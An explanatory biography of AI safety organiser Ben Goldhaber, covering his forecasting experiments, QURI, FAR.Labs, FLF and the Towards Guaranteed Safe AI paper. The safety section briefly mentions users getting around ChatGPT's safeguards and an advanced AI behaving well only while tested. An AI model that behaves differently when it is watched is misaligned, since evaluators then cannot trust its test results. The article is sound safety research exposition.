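# Ben Goldhaber: forecasting research, FAR.Labs and guaranteed safe AI

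## Ben Goldhaber's roles and the organisations he worked for

Ben Goldhaber organises research on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. He began with experiments in forecasting. From mid-2023 to early 2025 he directed FAR.Labs, a coworking space for AI safety researchers in Berkeley, California. He then moved to the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which supports people building AI tools for better reasoning. While at FAR.Labs he co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a paper proposing that developers back claims about an AI system's safety with numerical guarantees.

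Goldhaber ran FAR.Labs, a coworking space that is one programme of the nonprofit FAR.AI. He did not run FAR.AI itself, whose co-founder and chief executive is Adam Gleave. FAR.AI's profile page, *Ben Goldhaber*, dates his directorship from mid-2023 to early 2025 and the guaranteed safe AI paper to 9 May 2024. The paper therefore comes from his time at FAR.AI, although the profile now shows FLF's name under his.

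The best evidence for the years before 2023 comes from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that studies forecasting and has Goldhaber on its board. QURI dates the start of his forecasting work to 2018 in a timeline of its history. It also names two of his employers in the technology industry in an undated team list: Google, and HASH, a company that made simulation software. Goldhaber's dated posts on the forum LessWrong help establish when he held his later roles.

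| Dates | Role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the HASH job, years unknown | Google, position unknown | QURI's team list |
| From 2018 | Parallel Forecast, a forecasting project he began with Jacob Lagerros | QURI's timeline |
| 2019 or later, exact start unknown | Board member of QURI | QURI's timeline; FAR.AI's profile, *Ben Goldhaber* |
| At some point between 2020 and mid-2023 | Strategy engineer at HASH | QURI's team list |
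| Mid-2023 to early 2025 | Director of FAR.Labs | FAR.AI's profile, *Ben Goldhaber* |
| By May 2025 | Future of Life Foundation, job title unknown | FAR.AI's profile, *Ben Goldhaber*; Goldhaber's dated posts |

The dates for HASH are an inference. QURI's team list gives the job as current, and gives its president Ozzie Gooen's post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as past. Gooen left that institute in 2020, so the list must be from 2020 or later, and it very probably predates Goldhaber's start at FAR.Labs. He may have joined HASH before the list was written. He published ten forum posts between September 2019 and August 2020, then only two in the three years before he announced FAR.Labs. This fits a spell in industry, but it is weak evidence because people post less for many reasons.

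### What a probabilistic forecast is

Parallel Forecast and QURI both worked with probabilistic forecasts, which assign a probability to a precisely defined outcome. An example is "There is a 70% chance that the central bank raises its main rate before 1 July." A statement such as "The central bank will probably raise interest rates soon" does not qualify, because readers can disagree afterwards about what "probably" and "soon" meant.

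One outcome can't show that a 70% forecast was wrong, since the forecaster also allowed a 30% chance that the event would not happen, so testing a forecaster takes many forecasts. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seventy of every hundred events they give a 70% chance should happen. Calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days in a city can say "30%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A useful forecaster also moves towards 0% or 100% when the evidence allows it, and researchers use scoring rules that reward both qualities.

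When a question is about a quantity, such as how many papers a laboratory will publish next year, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over the possible answers. She can write it as a cumulative distribution function, F, where F(x) is the probability that the answer is x or less. If she sets F(5) = 0.05 and F(20) = 0.95, she puts 5% on five or fewer papers, 90% on six to 20, and 5% on more than 20.

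Forecasts that skip this discipline are hard to learn from. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a study of past attempts to predict events ten or more years ahead, reached few conclusions about accuracy. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, and forecasters rarely stated their confidence numerically. Even when a forecast was precise, the information needed to check it could be difficult to find. In most cases there was also no simple baseline for comparison, so it was unclear how hard the questions had been.

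### QURI, Parallel Forecast and Foretold.io

Goldhaber's FAR.AI profile lists only a board seat as his connection to QURI, but QURI's own history shows a closer tie. He and Lagerros began Parallel Forecast in 2018. Also in 2018, Gooen, a programmer who had built the estimation tool Guesstimate in 2016, joined the Future of Humanity Institute and started his own research on forecasting there. By QURI's account, it was founded in 2019 to facilitate future projects by both Parallel Forecast and Gooen, so it was partly a way to continue work that Goldhaber had already started.

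QURI set aside a separate budget for Parallel Forecast, which Goldhaber and Lagerros managed, while Gooen ran the institute and its general budget. Donations went to the general budget unless the donor specified Parallel Forecast. By the time QURI described this arrangement, the Parallel Forecast budget was inactive, and QURI said the projects on its website were Gooen's new work. Goldhaber's board seat alone is therefore not a reason to credit him with QURI's later software.

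Goldhaber helped to organise a 2019 experiment on amplifying research through forecasting. QURI calls it "our" experiment in its team list, where it also thanks the contractor Elizabeth Van Nostrand for her part in it. The institute evidently regarded the experiment as part of its own history.

No public document suggests that Goldhaber was ever on QURI's staff. Gooen's *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (2026) lists the full-time staff as the researcher Nuño Sempere for a few years, then the engineer Slava Matyuhin, and for the last year mainly Gooen himself. It lists Goldhaber as a board member, along with Lagerros, Andrew Critch and Abigail Olvera. Gooen also thanks "many collaborators and contractors" without naming them, so Goldhaber may have done some paid work, but no public document shows a salary or a contract for him. The date he joined the board, the size of the Parallel Forecast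 budget and the year it fell idle are also undocumented.

Gooen writes that he started QURI himself, and the institute's timeline, which doesn't name a founder, is compatible with that. Neither account calls Goldhaber a co-founder, so the safest description of him is an early partner and long-standing board member.

Foretold.io, the website that hosted the 2019 experiments, came from Ozzie Gooen's side of this partnership. Gooen's *Introducing Foretold.io* described it as an open-source prediction registry, a place where people post questions, record forecasts and later check how they did. He had spent much of the previous year programming it. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism community, had given the project $90,000, of which he had spent about $25,000, mostly on programming and design.

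Foretold.io accepted arbitrary probability distributions, whereas most forecasting tools of the time limited users to yes-or-no questions, fixed categories or fairly simple curves. It stored a full cumulative distribution function for each forecast and reused the editor from Guesstimate, in which a user can type a range such as "5 to 20" and get a distribution back. Users could also form private communities around their own sets of questions. Gooen had talked to several effective altruist organisations that ran internal forecasts and found that almost all of them used Google Docs, largely because no existing platform handled private groups easily. Programmers could connect bots, and the site scored each bot separately.

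In the same announcement, Ozzie Gooen said that he had been working "particularly closely with Ben Goldhaber of Parallel Forecast" and that he planned for a nonprofit to support the platform. QURI became that nonprofit, and Gooen later counted Foretold among its projects. The experiments therefore combined Goldhaber and Lagerros's forecasting project with software that Gooen had begun before QURI took it on.

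QURI stayed small. It gained US tax-exempt status in 2020 and that year helped Epidemic Forecasting with operations, funding and judgemental forecasts, which people make by weighing evidence themselves instead of running a statistical model. By June 2022 it had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*. Its main products were tools for reasoning with uncertain numbers. Guesstimate works like a spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges, and Squiggle is a small programming language for the same purpose. Gooen and his colleagues also wrote more than 90 posts for the EA Forum.

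In 2026 Gooen left to work on AI safety at Google DeepMind and put the institute into maintenance mode. QURI now has no full-time employees and plans no new research. Gooen expects its committed funds to keep the main tools online for at least four years, but he is formally closing Foretold.io, which had not worked for some time. He remains president of the board. He writes only that the board "has included" Goldhaber and others, so it is unclear whether Goldhaber is still a member.

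### FAR.AI and FAR.Labs

Gleave co-founded FAR.AI in July 2022 and leads it with its president, Karl Berzins, the other listed co-founder. Its researchers study how advanced AI systems fail and how to make them safer. The organisation also makes grants and holds events to get other researchers working on the problems it prioritises, tests models before release for the companies that build them, and advises governments. It says it aims to close the gap between safety research and its adoption, so that techniques that work in papers are used in deployed systems.

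FAR.Labs is a shared office in Berkeley for AI safety researchers. Goldhaber announced it on LessWrong on 29 September 2023, a few months after his directorship began.

His work at FAR.AI went beyond the office, however. In *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, an interview about the 2024 paper on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said he worked at FAR.AI and that the goal there was to incubate new AI safety agendas that could have a high impact. He said that several senior researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and David Dalrymple, had met at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and noticed that their separate research plans were converging. Goldhaber and his co-author Nora Ammann set out to make the shared framework clearer to outsiders, first through a series of workshops and then through the paper.

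This explains how the director of a coworking space came to write a technical position paper with some of the best-known scientists in the field. By his own account, he helped them find out where they agreed and turned the result into a document that others could build on. It is unclear from the interview who wrote which parts, or how much of the paper's technical content is his.

Goldhaber has since left FAR.AI. Its staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, does not list him among the leadership, staff, collaborators, advisers or board members.

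### The Future of Life Foundation

Goldhaber works for the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), which is separate from the Future of Life Institute, an older nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Soon after he arrived, the foundation launched a programme that its *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* (2025) describes as an "incubator fellowship". It pays researchers and software builders a stipend while they develop pilot projects, with advice from people in related fields. They build AI tools for coordination, which help groups act together, and for epistemics, which help people form accurate beliefs. FLF thinks such tools could be decisive in averting existential risk, meaning a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

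This is closer to forecasting, where Goldhaber started, than to running an office, because a forecasting platform is itself an epistemics tool. He was still interested in the subject in November 2025, when he asked on LessWrong for examples of communities where AI was already improving epistemics.

It is unclear exactly when he started at FLF. His FAR.Labs role ended in early 2025, and his LessWrong posts include the fellowship announcement, dated 19 May that year, so he was very likely working with the foundation by then. His FAR.AI profile lists the foundation under his name without a title. No public source appears to show that he changed jobs in 2026.

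## Forecasting experiments and published predictions, 2019 to 2023

In December 2019 Goldhaber, Lagerros, Gooen and their colleagues published an attempt to extend a trusted researcher's judgement to more questions than she had time to investigate. They asked a crowd of forecasters to predict what she would conclude about a set of historical claims, and called the method amplification. If the predictions were good enough, people could use them in place of her judgement on claims she hadn't examined.

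*Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) had already suggested that people, and later AI systems, could predict the results of slow, thorough evaluations. The team also drew on Iterated Amplification, an approach to AI alignment associated with the researcher Paul Christiano. Their own aim was the more practical one of helping organisations in the effective altruism community, which were short of people who could weigh claims across many fields, for example to decide which grants to make.

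### How the experiment worked

*[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes the design of the team's experiment. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks", blog posts in which she tests a book's reliability by checking a few of its claims. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the industrial revolution in Western Europe, and added a question about the reliability of the whole book. One claim was that pre-industrial Britain had a legal climate more favourable to industrialisation than continental Europe did. She rated each claim's importance from 1 to 10 and spent three minutes on an initial estimate.

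Van Nostrand usually gave her estimates as distributions over the percentages from 0 to 100, showing where she expected her view to settle after ten more hours of research. She did this because an initial estimate, such as a 70% chance that a claim is true after three minutes' thought, might change with more work.

The forecasters then predicted what Van Nostrand would say about each claim after researching it for about 45 minutes, and wrote comments explaining their reasoning. Each received a base payment, plus a bonus that depended on how far they beat the group's combined forecast. They did not know which claims she would check, so they had an incentive to try hard on all of them.

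This uncertainty is meant to let the method handle more claims than the judge has time to check. If she can check only ten of 100 claims, each has a 10% chance of being checked, so the organisers must offer ten times as much per checked claim to keep a forecaster's expected payment the same as if the judge checked them all. The prize fund therefore grows with the number of claims, while the judge's workload stays the same. In the experiment, however, she checked eight of the ten claims, so each had an 80% chance of being checked. It is still unclear whether forecasters would work as hard if the chance were 10% or 1%.

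Van Nostrand spent six hours on the eight claims, which she picked with a random number generator. To help her without steering her, the team gave her the evidence from the forecasters' comments but removed their opinions. For example, one forecaster thought the claim about Britain's legal climate was probably true, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed arbitrary power and strengthened the merchants. The team showed Van Nostrand this history but not the forecaster's conclusion. After making her own estimates, she read all the forecasts and the full comments and was free to revise her estimates, but she didn't change any of them.

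She also tested her own consistency. She spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and entered new estimates. The team found her highly consistent. This suggests that she turned evidence into numbers steadily, though her historical judgments could still be wrong.

### What the scores mean

The team used a version of the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gave that outcome 100% scores 0, and the score falls without limit as the probability approaches zero.

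Under the log score, a forecaster gets her highest expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, her expected score with base-2 logarithms is 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or about −0.88. If she says 90% instead, it is 0.7 × log₂(0.9) + 0.3 × log₂(0.1), or about −1.10. For any belief q and stated probability p, the expected score q log(p) + (1 − q) log(1 − p) is highest when p equals q.

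Nineteen forecasters came from a mailing list that the team had built through forecasting platforms and events close to effective altruism. Some were as skilled as the best forecasters in public tournaments, while others were just good with numbers. The average of their final forecasts scored about −0.5. A second group, hired through the crowdwork site Positly, scored about −4, as did Van Nostrand's three-minute estimates.

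The team roughly translates a score of −0.5 as giving 70% to something that happens, and −4 as giving it about 5%. Those figures fit base 2, where log₂(0.7) is −0.51 and log₂(0.05) is −4.3. But in a comment under *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, the team gives the formula with natural logarithms, which would make the probabilities about 61% and 2%. The gap between the two scores is large in either base. Both translations are loose because the forecasters were predicting whole distributions, not single events.

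Some of this gap may reflect caution more than knowledge. The log score heavily penalizes a narrow distribution when the answer falls outside it, and most of the improvement on Van Nostrand's initial estimates came from the first two forecasts. The team suggested that averaging two or three distributions might add most of the missing uncertainty. It gave two other explanations for the early gains: the first person to forecast on most questions was also one of the best, and later forecasters may have stayed too close to the average on their screens. The team also noticed that mixing the forecasts with a flat distribution would have improved them. A good follow-up would therefore widen the judge's quick estimates by formula, which takes almost no effort, and measure how much the forecasters add beyond that.

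### What the forecasts cost

To work out what the forecasters contributed, the team treated the mean of Van Nostrand's final distribution as the true answer. It then compared two improvements on her initial estimates, weighting each claim by importance:

value ratio = (forecasters' score − initial score) ÷ (her final score − initial score)

A ratio of 100% would mean that the forecasters had supplied as much information as Van Nostrand's own research. The team divided the ratio by the relative cost, estimating that a forecast from the group of 19 cost 120% as much as asking her directly. The resulting benefit-cost ratio appears as 73% in one place and 72% in another. Multiplying by 1.2 shows that the forecasters supplied about 88% of the information that her research added, or 86% with the lower figure.

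On these numbers, paying Van Nostrand to do more research would have been better, provided she had the time. But the cost figure is rough, because it comes from a survey of the forecasters, who spent an average of about 30 minutes per claim, and includes an estimate of what else they could have done with that time. It leaves out the organisers' own work, which would make the method less cost-effective. A smaller group might make it more cost-effective, since two forecasts accounted for most of the benefit.

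The crowdworkers had a negative value ratio because they gave Van Nostrand's final answer less probability than she had given it after three minutes. Their log score was still very slightly better than hers. The team tentatively suggested that this was because the crowdworkers' wider distributions sometimes matched the spread of her final view better, though they were worse at locating its centre.

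### How far to trust the result

The team called the project an exploration and said that no single result was highly robust. The project had only one judge, one book and eight checked claims. The method had also worked in only one of the team's three attempts. In two smaller, earlier trials, the crowd predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions poorly, possibly because those trials used about a tenth of the forecasting effort.

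The comparison with crowdworkers is less reliable than the scores suggest. The team added this group after the main experiment, and its members did not know that Van Nostrand would be the judge. They were paid about $15 an hour, put in less effort, and never used the more flexible distributions that protect a forecaster from heavy losses. The 95% confidence intervals for the two groups overlapped for 80% to 90% of the experiment. However, the recruited forecasters did better on every question, which is evidence of a real difference.

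Another problem is that Van Nostrand read evidence the forecasters had selected. If they all cited the same events, they could push her towards the conclusion they had predicted. She informally estimated that their comments saved her between zero and 60 minutes per question, so the material was sometimes substantial. The team proposed repeating the test on questions with known answers and hiding the comments from the judge.

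Hiding them would not remove biases that the judge and the forecasters shared. One commenter pointed out that people close to the effective altruism and rationality communities might distrust conventional wisdom on the same topics as Van Nostrand does. They would then predict her judgments well even where she was wrong, and outsiders would look like worse forecasters than they were. A team member replied that they had not been confident that the work brought anyone much closer to the truth.

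The method may also work best on the questions that matter least. The team gives the example of a venture capitalist who uses a crowd to predict her investment decisions. The crowd always predicts that she will decline, and is right 99 times in 100. But the one company she would have backed may be worth more than the other 99 combined, so the crowd's accuracy is useless to her.

### Is it better than hiring researchers?

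The most probing criticism came from a commenter who asked what made this amplification "in more than a trivial sense". Someone with 100 questions could hire ten people, give them ten questions each and pay them by how good their work looked, since judging research is usually much easier than doing it. An employer can also reward a clear explanation, or a warning that the employer is biased, whereas the forecasting scheme pays only for matching the judge's eventual answer.

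The commenter also argued that forecasters have little reason to use private information that the judge is unlikely to discover, because the judge's answer won't reflect it. If everyone can find the relevant facts easily, no forecaster has an advantage. The scheme works best when a forecaster knows something that others don't but that the judge will find.

Goldhaber answered that a method counts as "amplification" if it is clearly more efficient, giving equal results for less money and time or better results for the same, and if it can scale without costs growing out of proportion. A group that could reproduce a researcher's checks of 100 claims at ten times her speed, and then do the same for 1,000, would qualify. He expected ordinary hiring to scale less well, since a growing staff eventually needs a personnel department and performance reviews. He conceded that the distinction was fuzzy.

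By Goldhaber's tests, the experiment did not demonstrate amplification. The forecasters provided 88% of the value of asking Van Nostrand at 120% of the cost, and because eight of the ten claims were checked, there was little scaling to observe. The experiment did show that a motivated group can sometimes predict a careful researcher's conclusions well, which is close to the "existence proof" the team said it wanted.

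Gooen accepted more of the criticism, agreeing that employing people could count as amplification and that the scheme did not yet reward good explanations. He thought its advantages would come from letting forecasters see the group's current estimate, learn from one another and compete, and from data that organisers could use to improve the process. He expected it to be relatively expensive in the short term. Another benefit, according to another reply, was that junior researchers could build a reputation by predicting senior ones, without needing to know the right people.

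Other commenters worried about the payments. One asked why forecasters who couldn't lose money wouldn't gamble on extreme answers. The team replied that overconfident forecasters do worse on average under the log score. But a scoring rule only works fully if bad forecasts are penalized, and an open website that never takes money back will pay people to sign up and guess. The team had avoided this by combining a fixed fee with a bonus and inviting people it mostly trusted. It acknowledged that a public version would be harder to run.

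### Forecasting together

The bonus in the December experiment discouraged cooperation because forecasters had to beat the group's average to earn it, and sharing a useful fact improved that average. Several people still wrote detailed comments explaining their own reasoning, but they did not discuss one another's.

In September 2019, Goldhaber co-wrote a post on structured, cooperative forecasting sessions, after eight months of holding them on most Sundays. The format adapts the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. In Delphi, experts make estimates, share their reasons and then estimate again. Goldhaber's participants were skilled forecasters who often knew little about the subject, so the sessions added time for research and for building a shared understanding of the question.

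Four to twelve people agree on what the question means, and each makes a private forecast. They discuss the forecasts, then consider points such as how often similar things have happened, what is particular to this case and what would change their minds. Finally, they forecast again and compare the changes. Most of this happens in silence in a shared document, so that several people can work on different points at once. In one session, the group considered whether growth in the computing power used for AI would stall for two years.

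The organisers were confident that the sessions helped people understand a question, but less sure that the sessions avoided groupthink. They had not tried keeping participants anonymous, as the original Delphi method did. They based their views on their own experience, and understanding a question better does not guarantee a more accurate forecast.

Goldhaber also co-wrote a guide to writing AI forecasting questions that month, with a database of examples. Precise questions often miss what people want to know. "What will the best score on this test be next year?" is much easier to settle than "How close are we to human-level AI?" Some members of the amplification team had set up an AI Forecasting Resolution Council to deal with this problem. Forecasters could predict what trusted judges would decide, as they later did with Van Nostrand, so the questions could stay fairly loose.

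On 30 December 2019 Goldhaber invited LessWrong readers to post predictions for the 2020s and created a space on Foretold.io to record them. In January 2020 he published a post-mortem on forecasts by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. He never found a tool he could reliably use for his own predictions. The predictions that interested him most were small and quick, such as whether a cough meant he was getting ill, and recording them took too much effort.

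### Solving problems by relay

In July 2020 Goldhaber and a co-author published an experiment called "Solving Math Problems by Relay". Participants took turns working on a problem, and each could pass only limited information to the next. It was a test related to factored cognition, the idea that people can solve a hard problem by dividing it among workers who each see only a small part. Goldhaber said that if groups found the relay easy, the next step might be competitions between teams.

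The amplification experiment had mostly not tested this kind of teamwork, because each forecaster could work on a whole claim alone. In a relay, a good idea is lost if the person who has it can't explain it in time. Goldhaber compared the relay with other research in which people passed on strategies for using a tool. In that research, an explanation of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon.

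### The protectionism prediction

Goldhaber made a political prediction in his January 2023 post "Protectionism will Slow the Deployment of AI". He argued in the comments that the United States could slow AI greatly without new federal laws. Government agencies could stretch their existing powers if the political climate favoured it, as he thought the executive branch had done when it halted evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. He accepted that competition with China was a plausible reason for the government not to slow AI, but doubted that it would outweigh the protectionist pressure. He thought the competition might instead favour large companies, which would receive money and an informal licence to operate in some areas while staying out of others.

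AI has spread quickly since then, including in 2025 and 2026, so protectionism has not brought deployment close to a halt. A weaker version of the prediction could still be right, because rules that protect a profession might delay AI there while its use grows everywhere else. But nobody can observe how quickly AI would have spread without those rules, so it is hard to tell whether they "slow" it. To make the prediction testable, Goldhaber would have had to name a profession, a restriction and a date, and give a probability.

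## The case for guaranteed safe AI and the bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber came to guaranteed safe AI (GS AI), the idea of backing safety claims with numbers, through the work of David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad. Goldhaber later wrote on LessWrong that a post explaining Dalrymple's plan convinced him the plan was crazy but "maybe not impossible", and led him to work on the joint paper.

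*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has 17 authors from 13 institutions. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse of Oxford University were the lead authors, with six others as core authors. Goldhaber and Nora Ammann were two of the nine contributing authors and, according to the statement of contributions, led the project's coordination. In his interview with Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber made a point of crediting Dalrymple and Skalse with the drafting.

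### Why testing is not enough

Developers mostly judge a model's safety by testing it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

A test result also holds only while conditions stay the same. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles on similar roads, though a car that fails once per million miles on average would still have about a 37% chance of covering that distance without a failure. The failure rate may also rise later if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. An advanced AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

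Guaranteed safe AI takes civil engineering as its model. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. Goldhaber wants AI developers to make a similar "affirmative case" for safety. Before an AI system helps run a power grid, for example, its developer should be able to estimate the chance that its plans will push the grid outside agreed limits.

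### World model, specification and verifier

A GS AI system needs an explicit world model, separate from the AI. The model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns probabilities for what happens next. It can return a set of probability distributions when the modellers don't know which one is right.

The safety specification, ψ, assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the rule by which the AI chooses its actions) and a world model *m*, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system passes if the result is in a permissible range. Ideally, the public would help decide that range. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, which is very hard outside simple settings.

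The AI can remain a black box, since the verifier only has to check what it proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be easier than making the AI's reasoning understandable. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if developers managed to build it:

| Component | Lower levels | Middle levels | Upper levels |
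|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, or a trained black-box simulator | Machine-learned causal models, which experts spot-check (2) or fully audit (3) | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics (4), or a specification that holds in every possible world (5) |
| Specification (0–7) | None, human judges, or ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Handwritten rules for limited properties (3), logic with neural components (4), or AI-written parts that people audit (5) | Handwritten rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything humans might want in all contexts (7) |
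| Verifier (0–10) | No guarantee, or tests of increasing thoroughness (1–5) | Methods that would cover every input if they ran forever (6–7) | A known limit on what remains unchecked (8), a sound bound on the probability of failure (9), or such a bound with a proof people can read (10) |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Developers can mix levels within a system, for instance by modelling a car's sensors rigorously and pedestrians more loosely. Because pedestrians can't be predicted precisely, the model can list several things a pedestrian might do without assigning probabilities to them. The car's plan must then pass verification in every case, which makes the car more cautious.

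### Following one action of a self-driving car

Labenz and Goldhaber used a self-driving car to explain the framework, and the paper includes a similar example. Suppose a person steps into the road and the car's neural network proposes swerving across a double yellow line, towards a cyclist coming the other way.

The world model represents the positions and speeds of the car, the person and the cyclist, and predicts their movements over the next five seconds. The cyclist's reaction is uncertain, so the predictions allow for her to brake, swerve or carry on.

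The specification ranks the rules the car must follow, putting "don't hit anyone" above "stay in your lane". Goldhaber used the example of a double yellow line to show why specifications are hard to write. A car should almost never cross one, but sometimes crossing is the only way to avoid hurting someone.

The verifier then calculates the chance of a collision for each of the cyclist's possible reactions. Say the results are one in ten million, one in five million and one in two million. It has to use the worst of these, and it approves the swerve only if

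max over *m* of P(violation | action, *m*) < ε

where ε is the highest risk that society will accept. If ε is one in a million, the car may swerve. The guarantee is that the probability of a violation is below ε *if the world model is right*.

That condition can matter more than ε. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability δ of being wrong at each of *n* steps, a plan proved safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. Suppose each step lasts a tenth of a second and δ is one in 10,000. Over five seconds, or 50 steps, that probability is 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The model's errors could then cause a failure one time in 200, which makes a limit of one in a million almost meaningless.

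Under this proposal, the car would therefore keep comparing what happens with what the model predicted. If the two diverge, a simpler backup system would take over and bring the car to a safe stop, because switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous. Approving only a few seconds of driving at a time also makes verification easier.

### Goldhaber's own version of the case

Goldhaber and Ammann disagreed slightly about how far the approach could go. She said it was not a way to get a "verifiably safe natural language chatbot", while he would only say "not yet". He favours an "oil spot strategy", starting in narrow domains such as physical infrastructure and software and spreading outwards as AI makes it easier to build world models. Each secured domain would also leave fewer targets for criminals and rogue AI systems. He was unsure whether world models or specifications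 would be the bottleneck. In an earlier LessWrong comment, he worried that simulating hundreds of millions of people might be prohibitively expensive.

He also wants specifications to reflect many people's values. Labenz had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic's Claude 3 to do something harmful for a good cause, and asked whether such a model might be more ethical than any rules people could write down. Goldhaber replied that he would trust Claude over someone picked at random from the phone book, but that neither should decide alone, because a single ruler, human or AI, can't gather enough information about what everyone else wants. He accepted that a pluralistic system might lose some benefits an ideal ruler could provide, but he expected it to do better over time.

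Goldhaber was increasingly concerned about races between AI developers, which could end badly even if no system was badly misaligned. He hoped that guarantees would help rivals cooperate, because each side could inspect the world model and specification behind the other's claims. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, which depend on the parties' ability to check one another's activities. But a rival would also need to know that a company was running the system it had verified, and a proof about the AI's plans can't establish that without trustworthy hardware.

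Goldhaber shared critics' doubts that the approach was scalable and tractable, since even one domain could take a massive effort. He was more optimistic than they were because he expected better AI tools and more public appetite for huge engineering projects as AI advanced.

### The fourteen projects

In August 2024 Goldhaber and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *Provably Safe AI*, a summary of their discussions the month before. It concerns a stricter branch of GS AI, which *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) called the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) was more modest, allowing that GS AI might not be the only way to get guarantees.

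Goldhaber and Omohundro expected AI to transform how secure software is written. They wrote that a team might spend a year building a safe controller for an industrial process, but that in two years an AI tool might produce a verified one in an afternoon. They concluded that people should prepare by working out what to ask of such tools. They also thought governments would act only after a disaster, so plans should be ready in advance.

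Their 14 proposed projects include reusable specification libraries and translators between formal languages, so that a programmer could use theorems mathematicians had proved in another system. Others deal with the physical world, such as tamper-evident sensors, a provably secure camera network, a formal model of mechanical engineering, and a mechanical lock that nobody can pick.

Their expectations about mathematics have held up well. They reported that many researchers thought AI would prove theorems at PhD level in about two years. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a proof-writing contest, as the programmer Quinn Dougherty noted in his newsletter (*July 2024 Welcome Edition*, 2024). AlphaProof used Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. In July 2025,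 models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard.

The same can't be said of the post's hopeful scenario, in which a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 4 would start replacing the world's insecure software in 2025 and vulnerabilities would rapidly disappear. Researchers have made progress on narrower problems. *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), a later issue of Dougherty's newsletter, describes a prototype that makes a language model prove that every dangerous operation in its code is safe. The tool automatically generates the conditions to be proved, so the user doesn't have to write a formal specification. In a case study, the model's code provably avoided a flaw that lets attackers reach files outside a permitted folder. This works because "don't open files outside this folder" is easy to state. The physical projects have produced much less, as the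 bet on the lock illustrates.

### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an AI safety researcher, had turned down an offer to co-author the GS AI paper. He supported the research as one approach among several but thought the paper too enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. He argued that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around it, so none of the proposals would guarantee it. He suggested trying to write a world model and specification that would block dangerous outcomes in a biology laboratory without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who does valuable research in a risky field.

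Goldhaber answered by quoting the paper's concession that other routes to guarantees might exist. That addresses the complaint about dismissiveness, but not the laboratory. The paper's general reply to doubts about world models is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is only partly convincing, because an AI might predict the world well using a model that no human can audit. The authors accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when a model has to include people.

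Wei Dai, who has worked in cryptography, asked whether anyone understood human values well enough to formalise them. In an older post he had imagined an AI using a brilliant but false argument to persuade someone in an impregnable fortress to give up their goals. It is hard to say whether that person's property is still "secure". Dai also pointed out that cryptographers had taken decades to define much simpler concepts, and still sometimes proved a system secure under a definition that turned out to be wrong.

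Omohundro replied that society could leave the deepest philosophical questions for later but needed robust rules soon, because AI would attack voting, banking and communications. He suggested formalising mechanisms such as prediction markets. Dai said this was far less ambitious and would do nothing about AI-designed bioweapons, so he couldn't see how it was an alternative to pausing AI development. Omohundro called it a first stage. He said he would welcome a pause if one were possible, but people would need to use the time to build provably safe systems. Dai's objection still applies to any specification that depends on a broad idea of harm, though it is weaker against a specification for file access or a lock.

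A more technical dispute was over whether anyone could prove useful limits on how neural networks behave. Hatfield-Dodds doubted it, partly because the chips that run the networks don't always produce identical results. Omohundro said a proof needn't predict the exact result if it can show that the result lies within a safe interval. Another commenter objected that, for large models, these intervals become too wide to be useful. Omohundro illustrated the problem with the function *x* − *x*, where *x* is between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but a simple method treats the two *x*s as unrelated and returns the interval from −1 to 1. Better methods keep track of the relationship, though the commenter expected the computation they need to grow rapidly in large networks.

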